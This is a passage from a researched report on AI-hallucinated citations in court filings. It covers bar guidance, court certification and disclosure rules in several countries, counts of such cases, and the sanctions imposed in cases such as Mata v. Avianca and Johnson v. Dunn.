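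The Bar Council, which represents barristers, published guidance on generative AI in January 2024. It accepts the use of reliable tools but warns barristers that chatbots can invent cases and that users easily attribute human understanding to them. In June 2025, the High Court said in *Ayinde* that guidance alone was insufficient, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps to ensure lawyers followed it.

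In May 2025, the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts, on the basis that the system would not propose case law. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces. Because case research was excluded, the SRA did not have to decide how much checking would make such research safe.

Canada's provinces regulate their own lawyers, and the Federation of Law Societies publishes a model code for them. Under that code, lawyers are completely responsible for all work entrusted to them and must directly supervise the assistants who do part of it. The law societies of British Columbia and Ontario published guidance on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, and both remind lawyers to review what the tools produce. Like the American code, the Canadian code forbids lawyers to knowingly misstate the law to a court.

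Australian solicitors must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court. In December 2024, regulators in New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia issued a joint statement that is more specific than Opinion 512 about which tasks suit AI. It advises lawyers to limit AI to low-risk work that is easy to verify, such as drafting a polite email, and to avoid it for tasks such as analysing an unfamiliar area of law. Lawyers are most tempted to use AI research in unfamiliar areas, where they are least able to recognise a wrong answer.

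### Whether the existing rules are enough

Critics of new AI rules argue that lawyers already have to check their citations. *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, which examines a New York bill, lists duties and court powers that already cover false citations. Indisputably's *California’s Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* argues that the State Bar's proposals explain duties that most states' rules already imply. A rule written for one technology can also become outdated quickly. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticized the first California draft for not mentioning AI agents, although the court had asked the State Bar to consider them. The committee instead covered agents in its updated guidance, which is easier to revise than a rule.

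Supporters of explicit duties can point to a gap in the California rules. The candour rule covers what a lawyer does knowingly, and the competence rule covers failures that are intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. One careless false citation might fall under neither, though a disciplinary judge could well find that citing a case nobody had opened was reckless or grossly negligent. The proposed comment would not reliably close this gap. Comments to California's rules guide interpretation but are not a basis for discipline, so a comment requiring verification would be attached to a rule that still covers only knowing conduct. Senate Bill 574 does more, because its binding requirement to take reasonable steps does not depend on what the lawyer knew.

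A New York City Bar Association committee wants a national framework for AI in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Courts have also set their own requirements. New York's state courts now require lawyers to review AI-assisted papers carefully, and Florida's Supreme Court has amended its rules to require that cited authorities exist and are accurately cited.

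Advice alone has not stopped the problem. Of the 2,203 matters in the tracker that Demir cites, 1,264 date from 2026, long after Opinion 512. Wider use of AI and better detection would also raise that number, so the opinion may still have had some effect. Bar guidance varies in emphasis. Internet For Lawyers' summary of Mississippi's Opinion 267, from November 2024, focuses mainly on confidentiality, billing and disclosure to clients. The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticises both that opinion and the ABA's recent guidance as incomplete or imprecise.

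Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*, calls the false filings a "growing epidemic". An explicit duty to check citations would help lawyers who don't realise that a research tool can be wrong. It would have helped less in *Lacey*, where the firms never decided who would do the checking. Senate Bill 574's requirement that an attorney responsible for the filing personally verify each citation is the most likely to change such cases, because a team then has to decide which attorney that is.

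## What signing a court filing certifies

California's Senate Bill 574 will apply to lawyers' briefs from January 2027, but signing an American court filing was a promise to the judge long before anyone used AI to draft one. In federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out that promise, and many state rules resemble it. The judge in the case can enforce the promise without waiting for a bar complaint.

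### What Rule 11 asks of the signer

Under Rule 11(b), anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as delay, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. They also certify that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and that its denials of the other side's claims have a similar basis. A lawyer presents a paper by signing or filing it, or by relying on it later, for example at a hearing. Ripps and Drowatzky (1997), in *Federal Rule 11*, accordingly describe a duty of inquiry that lasts throughout the case.

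The rule does not mention citations. Judge Kevin Castel, who sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*, applied its second item to fake citations, reasoning that a fake opinion is not existing law. That reasoning works well when nothing else supports the argument, but when the argument is right and only the citation is false, a lawyer could say that the argument does rest on existing law. The *Zubulake* misquotation that Verma found, for example, left the law roughly correct. In *Rules Suggestion*, an email to the committee that drafts the rules, Barksdale (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Florida, notes that some judges see a gap here and are filling it with their own orders.

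The signer certifies all this only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but they must have formed that belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Before 1983, an honest belief was enough. The test is now what a reasonable person would have done, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991). A publisher of business directories had accused a competitor of copying ten deliberately false entries. The judge's clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses and found that nine of the ten entries contained no false information. The publisher's sincere belief in its accusation was no defence.

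How much inquiry is reasonable depends on facts such as how much time the signer had. Someone who takes over a case the night before a deadline might be excused for misreading a difficult opinion. It is hard to imagine circumstances that excuse citing a case nobody looked up, since looking up a case takes a minute or two.

*Business Guides* also describes the signer's duty as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". The Court was interpreting the 1983 version of the rule, but the 1993 revision kept the requirement of a reasonable inquiry. Signers may have an associate, another firm or a program do the checking, but they remain answerable for whether relying on that check was reasonable. The rule's drafters listed dependence on another lawyer among the relevant circumstances, so a partner who asked a careful associate to read every case has a fair argument. A partner who relied on a clean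 software report has a weaker one, because current checkers miss many wrong page citations and misdescribed holdings.

People without a lawyer make the same certification. A reasonable inquiry may be different for someone with no legal training or paid database, but they can still search CourtListener for free.

### The first orders on AI

On 30 May 2023, days after the false citations in *Mata* became news, Judge Brantley Starr in Dallas issued the first standing order on generative AI, which applied to every case before him. It required lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against printed reports or a traditional legal database.

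Other federal judges followed within weeks with different requirements. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Chicago, required parties to disclose that they had used AI and to name the tool. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade also required parties to identify the passages the AI had drafted.

Courts still differ in their rules on AI. Yeary (2026), in a survey of standing orders that she describes as incomplete, advises lawyers to check both the local rules and the individual judge's orders. Some judges have no standing order on AI. According to Baker Botts, a law firm, Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June 2026 that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, would not issue one.

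### Disclosing the use of AI

Judge Broderick in Manhattan requires any party that prepares a filing with generative AI to disclose that use and make a certification. His rule was still on Yeary's list in April 2026. Fuentes has withdrawn his order. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

Disclosing AI use helps a judge decide which filings to check more closely, but the disclosure becomes less informative as more lawyers use AI. Suppose that 5% of briefs written with AI contain a false citation, compared with 1% of other briefs. If one lawyer in ten uses AI, a disclosure raises the judge's estimate that a brief contains a false citation from 1.4% to 5%. If eight in ten use it, the estimate rises only from 4.2% to 5%. A disclosure also doesn't show whether anyone read the cases.

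Courts must also decide what counts as AI. In June 2024, the federal judges of western North Carolina ordered lawyers to certify that they had not used AI to prepare a brief, but exempted the AI inside Westlaw, Lexis and two similar services. A lawyer could therefore use the Westlaw tool that did badly in the Stanford audit and still truthfully sign the certification.

The best argument for disclosing AI use is that it alerts lawyers who share the drafting. Judge Nina Wang of the federal court in Colorado requires an AI certification in every filing, whether or not the drafters used AI. The District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who contributed to the drafting to sign. Rev's *Colorado AI Rules for Lawyers* dates the order to 1 December 2025. In *Lacey*, such a rule would have required Copeland to reveal, before the brief was filed, that AI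 had helped prepare his outline, which would have given his colleagues at the other firm a reason to check it. The drawback is that lawyers must collect several signatures on every routine motion.

### Certifying that a person checked

Under Judge Wang's certification, the filer also states that a person has reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy and that every cited authority is real. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certification in November 2023. Lawyers and people representing themselves would have had to certify that they had not used generative AI in drafting or, if they had, that all the generated text had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human" (Strench, 2023).

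Most of the comments criticized the proposed rule. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reports that more than a dozen lawyers raised concerns, including that the rule could discourage beneficial uses of AI, and that a federal judge in Texas also opposed it. A piece in The Texas Lawbook argued that the certificate largely repeated existing rules and would lead to litigation about the certificate instead of the appeal. In the comments published by the Fifth Circuit (2024), Peter Winders of the law firm Carlton Fields instead objected that the proposal did not address the fundamental dangers of generative AI.

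The complaint about ambiguity seems justified. The certificate concerned drafting, so a lawyer who got a false case from a chatbot and then wrote the paragraph by hand could have certified that no AI was used in drafting, and the statement would have been literally true.

In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed rule on the use of AI. Mealey's *5th Circuit Won't Adopt Special Rule For Use Of AI* (2024) reports that the court considered lawyers' existing duties sufficient. According to Losey's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Decides Not To Adopt Its Proposed Rule* (2024), the court also warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence.

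Other courts have since moved the other way. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* explains that the federal court for eastern Texas, which already required people without lawyers to verify AI output, announced in October 2025 that it would extend the duty to everyone. NY Daily Record (2026) reports that the New York state courts' new Part 161 requires lawyers and parties who use AI to understand its limitations and keep fictitious authorities out of their papers.

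A Pennsylvania proposal would require court filers to certify that they had thoroughly reviewed any AI-generated content, including citations, quotations and summaries of legal principles, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026). Comments closed on 24 November, and the state's Supreme Court would have to approve the final version.

On 20 November 2026, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, published a rule of the kind the Fifth Circuit had rejected. From the start of 2027, lawyers and self-represented parties must certify that a person has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The certification covers the citations themselves, so it avoids the weakness in the Fifth Circuit's wording.

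### Vouching for authorities whatever the tool

Anyone who signs a court filing in Florida now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. The state's Supreme Court added this to Rule 2.515 on 28 May 2026, in case No. SC2026-0673. Several trial court circuits had adopted their own AI disclosure and certification orders, which the court called reasonable but a "patchwork". A companion order, printed with the opinion in the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), forbids lower courts to impose such requirements. Both changes took effect on 15 June 2026. At least one circuit, the Eighteenth, had already withdrawn its order on 1 June (*2026 Admin Order 26-24*, 2026).

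Texas proposed a more detailed version on 26 June 2026. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would have signers represent that they had read the filing and "verified its accuracy", including that none of its citations, quotations or holdings was invented. A parallel rule for appeals adds references to the trial record. The proposal would also make careless filings easier to penalise. The old rule covered filings that were both groundless and brought in bad faith or to harass, while the new one would treat each of these as a separate breach. The court expected the changes to take effect on 1 October, but Demir, writing in October, still called them a proposal.

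The texts cover different errors. The table applies their wording to the kinds of citation error. Only the first entry for Rule 11 reflects a court's ruling, and judges may disagree with the others.

| Error | Federal Rule 11(b) | Florida | Texas proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Covered, on Castel's reasoning | Covered | Covered |
| Wrong pincite | Probably not | Probably covered | Probably covered |
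| Invented quotation, but the law is right | Doubtful | Probably covered | Covered by name |
| Holding the case does not contain | Covered if nothing else supports the argument | Unclear | Covered by name |
| Overruled case cited as current law | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |

The Texas court adds that its rule does not apply to disputes about how to interpret an authority. Without that limit, lawyers could turn any disagreement over a precedent into an accusation of fabrication. But judges must still decide when a generous reading of a case becomes an invented holding.

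The texts also differ in how strict they are with a signer who tried to get it right. Florida qualifies the promise that a filing has good grounds with "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but not the promise about authorities. Under a literal reading, a lawyer who read the right case but typed 216 F.3d instead of 276 F.3d would break the promise about authorities, though a judge would be unlikely to punish the slip. The Texas wording concerns what the signer did. If "verified" means verified personally, a partner who signed after an associate had checked every case would be making a false statement in Texas, but a true one in Florida as long as the citations were correct.

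Barksdale proposes adding Florida's words to federal Rule 11 as a fifth item. The rule's opening phrase about a reasonable inquiry would then apply to them, so they would impose a milder duty than they do in Florida. This seems better because it names the duty to check citations without making an honest typing error a breach.

Her suggestion, dated 29 May 2026, was due before the federal committee on civil rules in October, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*. No decision seems to be public. Even with the committee's support, a change would probably take several years, because it must go through public comment, the Supreme Court and Congress. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the judiciary's wider work on AI rules as held up by doubts about the burden on lawyers and how to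 define AI. Florida's approach does not need a definition of AI. For now, a lawyer in Florida may face different rules in state court and before a federal judge, because the state's ban on local AI orders does not bind federal courts.

### England, Canada and Australia

English courts have no general requirement to disclose AI use. Parties sign a statement of truth, but it covers the facts in a document, and the accuracy of legal citations depends on the lawyers' professional duties. An older safeguard is that before many hearings, lawyers must give the judge copies of the cases they rely on, which they cannot do if a case does not exist. But this check comes late, and in *Ayinde* the false cases were in the written grounds that opened the claim. Since 2025, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has been considering whether England needs specific rules on AI.

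Canadian courts have tried both disclosure and certification. Manitoba's Court of King's Bench told parties in June 2023 to state how they had used AI in their materials. The Federal Court followed in December 2023, and its current notice requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any document with AI-generated content, but not where AI only suggested changes to text a person had written. Ontario chose a certification that does not mention AI. Since December 2024, a written argument in its civil courts must include a signed statement that the signer is satisfied that every listed authority is authentic.

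The Supreme Court of New South Wales has the most demanding requirements in Australia. Since February 2025, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare written submissions must state in them that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case. They may not rely solely on generative AI to check this. None of the American texts described above expressly prohibits a check done entirely by software, though those that require a human reviewer come close. Under the Supreme Court of Victoria's less strict 2024 guidelines, parties should ordinarily tell the court and each other about AI assistance.

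### Whether the rules change what lawyers do

Requiring lawyers to write that each citation is real may prompt them to check, even though, as critics of certification usually and correctly object, Rule 11 already imposes the duty. Ontario lawyers have to add such a sentence, while Florida lawyers make the promise simply by signing. Florida's rule therefore gives judges a clearer ground for a penalty, but it is less likely to prompt a check because it adds no reminder to the page. Explicit certificates can also stop working as reminders if offices paste the same sentence into every filing until nobody notices it.

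No published study appears to compare filings before and after a court adopted any of these rules. The indirect evidence is not encouraging for disclosure. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), a lawyer acknowledged using an AI research tool only after the Federal Court repeatedly asked about cases it could not find, although the duty to declare AI use had been in force for well over a year. In December 2025, a judge in Judge Broderick's court had to warn a party about fake citations and explain that the certification rules also apply to people without lawyers.

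Self-represented litigants may be the hardest people to reach with a standing order. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that about 60% of the 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database at the start of June involved self-represented litigants, who are less likely than lawyers to look for a particular judge's requirements.

Henderson reports that Charlotin says cases worldwide have fallen in 2026 and attributes the fall to greater awareness and better models. But more than half of the matters in the tracker Demir cites date from 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a fall unless the monthly number peaked early in the year. Even a clear fall would not show that court rules caused it, since the rules, the models and the publicity all changed at the same time.

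Researchers could study this in Florida, where some circuits had their own orders before June 2026 and others did not, until one rule replaced them all on a single day. They could sample filings from each circuit before and after that date and look up every citation. This would also catch the false citations that no judge noticed, which a database of court decisions leaves out.

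## Sanctions for false citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches in Paris, keeps the best-known record of court decisions about AI hallucinations. He started it in April 2025 to find out whether the problem was as big as people assumed. On 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases from around the world, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). More than half date from 2026, and many involve a real authority cited for something it does not support.

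### What the count includes

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case if a court discussed AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough. Charlotin does include some decisions that leave the use of AI unconfirmed, and calls this a judgement call.

A case can be in the database without anyone having paid a penalty. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 American cases. Self-represented litigants account for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The database lists a payment of more than one dollar in only 158 of the lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. The others include warnings and orders to explain the error. Hicks puts the number of decisions involving licensed lawyers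 worldwide at more than 800.

A false citation reaches the database only if someone notices it, the judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of that decision. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library compared his figures with those of the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw. The federal counts were close, at about 720 cases in his database, 673 on Lexis and 645 on Westlaw. The state counts were far apart, at about 340, 216 and 152 respectively, which suggests that all three miss many state decisions. In July 2025, when the database held 206 cases, Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more", according to MPR News (2025).

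Nobody has a good denominator for the rate of hallucinations in legal filings either. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares some 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million filed in the country since January 2023, and arrives at one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) describes the 719 cases then in the database as a tiny share of American litigation. But the 955 leaves out errors that nobody caught, and the 40 million includes cases that ended before anyone filed a legal argument and cases in which nobody used AI.

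Suppose that judges or opponents notice half of all filings with false citations, that judges mention a fifth of those in a decision, and that Charlotin finds half of those decisions. The database would then hold 5% of the true number, and Clio's 955 cases would represent about 19,000. That is still only one case in 2,100. The share of AI-assisted briefs that contain a false citation would be a more useful figure, but no one counts AI-assisted briefs.

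### The powers and the fault they require

A judge who finds a false citation has several powers to choose from. They differ in how blameworthy the lawyer must have been.

Federal trial courts usually impose sanctions under Rule 11(c). It allows a judge to sanction any lawyer, firm or party responsible for a filing that broke the signer's promise, after giving them notice and a chance to respond. The penalty may be no heavier than is needed to deter a repetition. An opponent seeking Rule 11 sanctions must first send the motion to the other side and wait 21 days before filing it. A lawyer who withdraws or corrects the challenged filing within this "safe harbour" period avoids the sanction.

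A judge can also start the process alone by issuing an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why a sanction is not warranted. The lawyer then has no safe harbour, so some appeals courts require more serious fault. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith, whereas an unreasonable failure to check is enough when an opponent brings the motion.

| Power | Who can face it | Fault required | What the court can order |
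|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11(c), on an opponent's motion | Lawyer, firm or party | Failure to make a reasonable inquiry | A penalty, instructions, or the opponent's fees |
| Rule 11(c), on the judge's initiative | Lawyer, firm or party | Bad faith in the Second Circuit; other circuits vary | A penalty paid to the court, or instructions |
| Inherent power | Anyone in the case | Generally bad faith, or conduct equivalent to it | Fees, removal from the case, dismissal or default |
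| Section 1927 of the federal judicial code | Lawyers | Prolonging a case "unreasonably and vexatiously"; courts disagree on whether recklessness is enough | The extra costs and fees this caused |
| Appellate Rule 46(c) | Lawyers in a federal appeals court | Conduct unbecoming a member of the bar, or breach of a court rule | Discipline, including fines and suspension |
| Appellate Rule 38 | Usually the party that appealed, and in many circuits its lawyer | A frivolous appeal | Damages and up to double costs |

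Courts have inherent power to control what happens before them, even without a statute. In *Chambers v. NASCO*, the case misquoted in *Harris*, the Supreme Court confirmed that this power covers bad-faith conduct even where a written rule also applies. If a judge uses it to award fees, the amount must match the costs that the misconduct caused.

Section 1927 is an imperfect basis for sanctioning false citations. In January 2026 the Fifth Circuit set aside about $13,000 in fees awarded under the statute against a lawyer who had sued without investigating his client's claims. His opponents had discovered the false allegations early, so he had not prolonged the case. The same difficulty arises when the other side quickly spots a fake citation.

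A judge may also refer the lawyer to the state's disciplinary authority. A referral can end a career, but the process is slow and the judge does not control the result.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a 2019 flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel.

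Steven Schwartz, who had handled the case in state court, researched and wrote the response. He was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. Their firm's research subscription gave poor access to federal cases, so Schwartz used ChatGPT. The brief they filed on 1 March cited at least six decisions that did not exist.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the cases. Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the brief. In April Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was going on vacation, but it was Schwartz who was going away. On 25 April LoDuca filed what he swore were copies of all but one of the decisions. ChatGPT had generated these copies too. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, lists a real appeals judge on the panel, and Castel described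 part of its legal analysis as "gibberish".

Castel ordered the lawyers to show cause, and on 25 May Schwartz finally told the court about ChatGPT. According to the Louisiana Law Blog (2023), the missteps Castel identified included giving false information to obtain the extension and offering "shifting and contradictory explanations" of where the cases came from.

Because Castel had acted on his own initiative in a court bound by the Second Circuit, he could sanction each lawyer only for bad faith, not for carelessness alone. Legal Dive quotes him as finding bad faith in "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". Conscious avoidance means suspecting the truth and deliberately not confirming it. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* elsewhere, failed to find it, and kept relying on it. He also told the court that ChatGPT had supplemented his research, when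 it had been his only source. LoDuca had sworn to the copies without checking them and lied about the vacation.

The bad-faith finding thus rests largely on what the lawyers did after Avianca questioned the citations. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* quotes Castel as writing that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the error when they read Avianca's brief or when he asked for copies of the cases. On the facts up to early March, he probably could not have fined them without a motion from Avianca.

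The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to send letters to Mata and to every real judge named as the author of a fake opinion. Above the Law noted with some surprise that he did not refer the lawyers for discipline. On the same day he dismissed Mata's suit because the deadline to sue had passed in 2021, so better citations would probably not have saved it.

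Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as an example. Westlaw and Lexis copied its full text into their databases, with links from its citations, and removed it within days. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* between 265 and 289 times, depending on the citator.

### From a fine to a lost case

Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Lee Dunst, a federal magistrate judge in New York, found that sanctions for false citations tended to fall between $1,500 and $5,000. It also reports that amounts rose during the rest of that year. Early offenders could plausibly say they had not known that chatbots invent cases, but by 2025 few judges accepted this excuse. Opponents had also begun asking for their legal fees. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that had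 discovered the fake citations.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. He had written the draft himself, asked ChatGPT to improve it, and run the result through other AI programs to look for errors. He had not read it again before filing. The opposing lawyers asked for their fees, but the court refused because they had not noticed the false quotations either.

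*Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025) shows how a judge can sanction lawyers without fining them. Lawyers from Butler Snow, a large firm, were defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner against a prisoner's lawsuit, and one of them added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. Judge Anna Manasco thought fines had plainly failed to stop this practice. She publicly reprimanded three of the lawyers, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar and made them give her order to their clients, opponents and judges in their other pending cases. Rule 11 does not cover motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, so she relied on the court's inherent power, which required her to find conduct equivalent to bad faith.

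The heaviest penalty a court can impose within a case is to decide it against the offending side. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (February 2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla in Manhattan entered a default judgment, without a trial, against a company whose lawyer had kept filing false citations after warnings. The court later also ordered payment of nearly $39,000.

Appeals courts became stricter in the same months. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (March 2026), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, fined two lawyers $15,000 each for fake citations and misrepresentations in their briefs. It also ordered them to pay the other side's fees for the appeal and double costs. The lawyers had disputed the court's right to ask how they wrote the briefs. In June, the Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them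 from practising before it for six months.

The largest sum on record against an American lawyer is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. The total covers two orders and includes the opponents' fees as well as penalties, so it reflects the cost of the litigation more than how much worse the conduct was than in *Noland*.

### What raises or lowers a penalty

Judges mention candour more often than anything else. The most detailed example is Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod's Fifth Circuit opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). A law firm was appealing against sanctions of about $33,000 for suing without a proper investigation. The court found 16 invented quotations, some of them about the limits on sanctions, and five serious misstatements of law or fact in the firm's reply brief.

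The lawyer who signed the brief initially replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. When the court asked more specific questions, she named six sources, two of which sell generative AI, and said she had used AI only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges read the case summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the false quotations there. They also pointed out that no public summary of case law could explain a false statement about what had happened in this lawsuit.

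They ordered her to pay $2,500 and wrote that the sanction would probably have been smaller if she had accepted responsibility. *Lnu v. Blanche* contains a similar remark. The Ninth Circuit told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and their opponents at once and to disclose where it came from.

A correction also has to address the claims that the false citations or quotations supported. In *Couvrette* the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law that the cases had supported, and the judge called this a cover-up. A Delaware lawyer did something similar in *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the state's Court of Chancery decided on 13 November 2026. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not exist, removed the quotation marks and left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

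Blaming someone else for false citations makes sanctions worse. In *People v. Crabill* (2023), a Colorado lawyer discovered false citations before a hearing, did not tell the judge and falsely blamed a legal intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

Courts also consider the number of errors and any earlier warnings. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance case after finding fictitious citations in three filings. The lawyer must also pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

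Using an expensive research product does not excuse a lawyer's errors. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted preparing a flawed brief with Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". LLRX infers that the lawyer used the tool after August 2025, and so probably used its new version. If so, *Farris* is one of the few pieces of public evidence that the current version still makes such errors, though a single brief cannot show how often.

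Candour does not predict the size of a sanction very well across courts. The lawyer in *Noland* admitted using ChatGPT when the court asked, yet paid four times as much as the evasive lawyer in *Fletcher*. Neither court had a scale to follow. Judges set the amount case by case, and those who want to warn the profession set higher ones. A lawyer who finds a false citation, tells everyone the same day and files a corrected brief may never prompt a written decision, so the known cases overrepresent lawyers who handled their errors badly.

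Persistent evasion about false citations can lead to suspension, as it did for Ohio attorney Arleesha Wilson on 24 November 2026, although her violations went well beyond AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four nonexistent cases for a client suing the city of Cleveland. When ordered to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. At a hearing she offered three other cases with similar names or different dates, and she admitted using AI only when the judge asked.

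The federal judge fined her $7,500 in October 2025. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. The state's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely, though the false citations alone would probably have brought a milder penalty. The complaint covered five client matters, and one pair of clients had won $625,000 from her for malpractice.

### Who in the chain pays

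Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. In practice, judges often don't sanction a firm that had taken precautions. The table includes *Lacey v. State Farm*, in which the special master made the firms pay but not the individual lawyers.

| Case | Lawyers | Firm | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Two share $5,000 with the firm | Shares the $5,000 | Lost the suit on its deadline |
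| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Three reprimanded, removed and referred | No sanction | Lost three of his lawyers |
| *Lacey* | No individual sanction | Two firms pay $31,100 | Lost her briefs and a request for documents |
| *Flycatcher* | Misconduct led to the default | Not the focus | Lost the case |
| Wilson's federal case | $7,500 | Not the focus | Not in contempt |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* | One pays $2,500 himself | No sanction | No direct penalty |

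The firm in *Leiske* had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa adds that the lawyer who filed the brief chaired the firm's own AI subcommittee. Sparing the firm gives other firms a reason to write policies and hold training sessions, but it also lets a firm avoid a penalty even when its policy did not stop the person who knew it best. Judges would do more good by asking whether anyone at the firm checks citations before a brief goes out.

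Seniority and signature do not determine who is sanctioned either. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with false authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third was local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The finding against him still matters because it confirms that receiving a brief late is no defence. But if courts routinely spared local counsel a fine in such cases, lead firms would have little reason to send their drafts earlier.

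The law only partly protects clients from being punished for their lawyers' false citations. Rule 11 forbids a judge to fine a represented party for its lawyer's bad legal arguments, since the client cannot be expected to check them. No similar rule prevents a default judgment, and a client who loses that way must sue the lawyer for malpractice to recover anything. A default for false citations is therefore hard to justify unless lesser penalties have failed, as Failla concluded they had. Even then, heavily fining and removing the lawyer would punish the person responsible.

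None of these decisions required the company behind an AI tool to pay anything. In *Fletcher*, the court did not establish which product had generated the quotations, and for most American cases involving lawyers, the database does not identify the tool.

Judges have been more lenient with people who represent themselves than with lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York state cases in a year with a warning or sanction over fake material. Six involved self-represented litigants, and none of them received a large fine. But a federal court in Mississippi made a self-represented plaintiff suing Amazon pay the costs of answering his fabricated citations.

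### Sanctions outside the United States

English courts can threaten lawyers who cite false cases with contempt of court, a sanction American judges rarely mention in these cases. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court dealt with two claims together. In the first, a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against his local council. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. In the second, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, a businessman suing a bank for about £89 million, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

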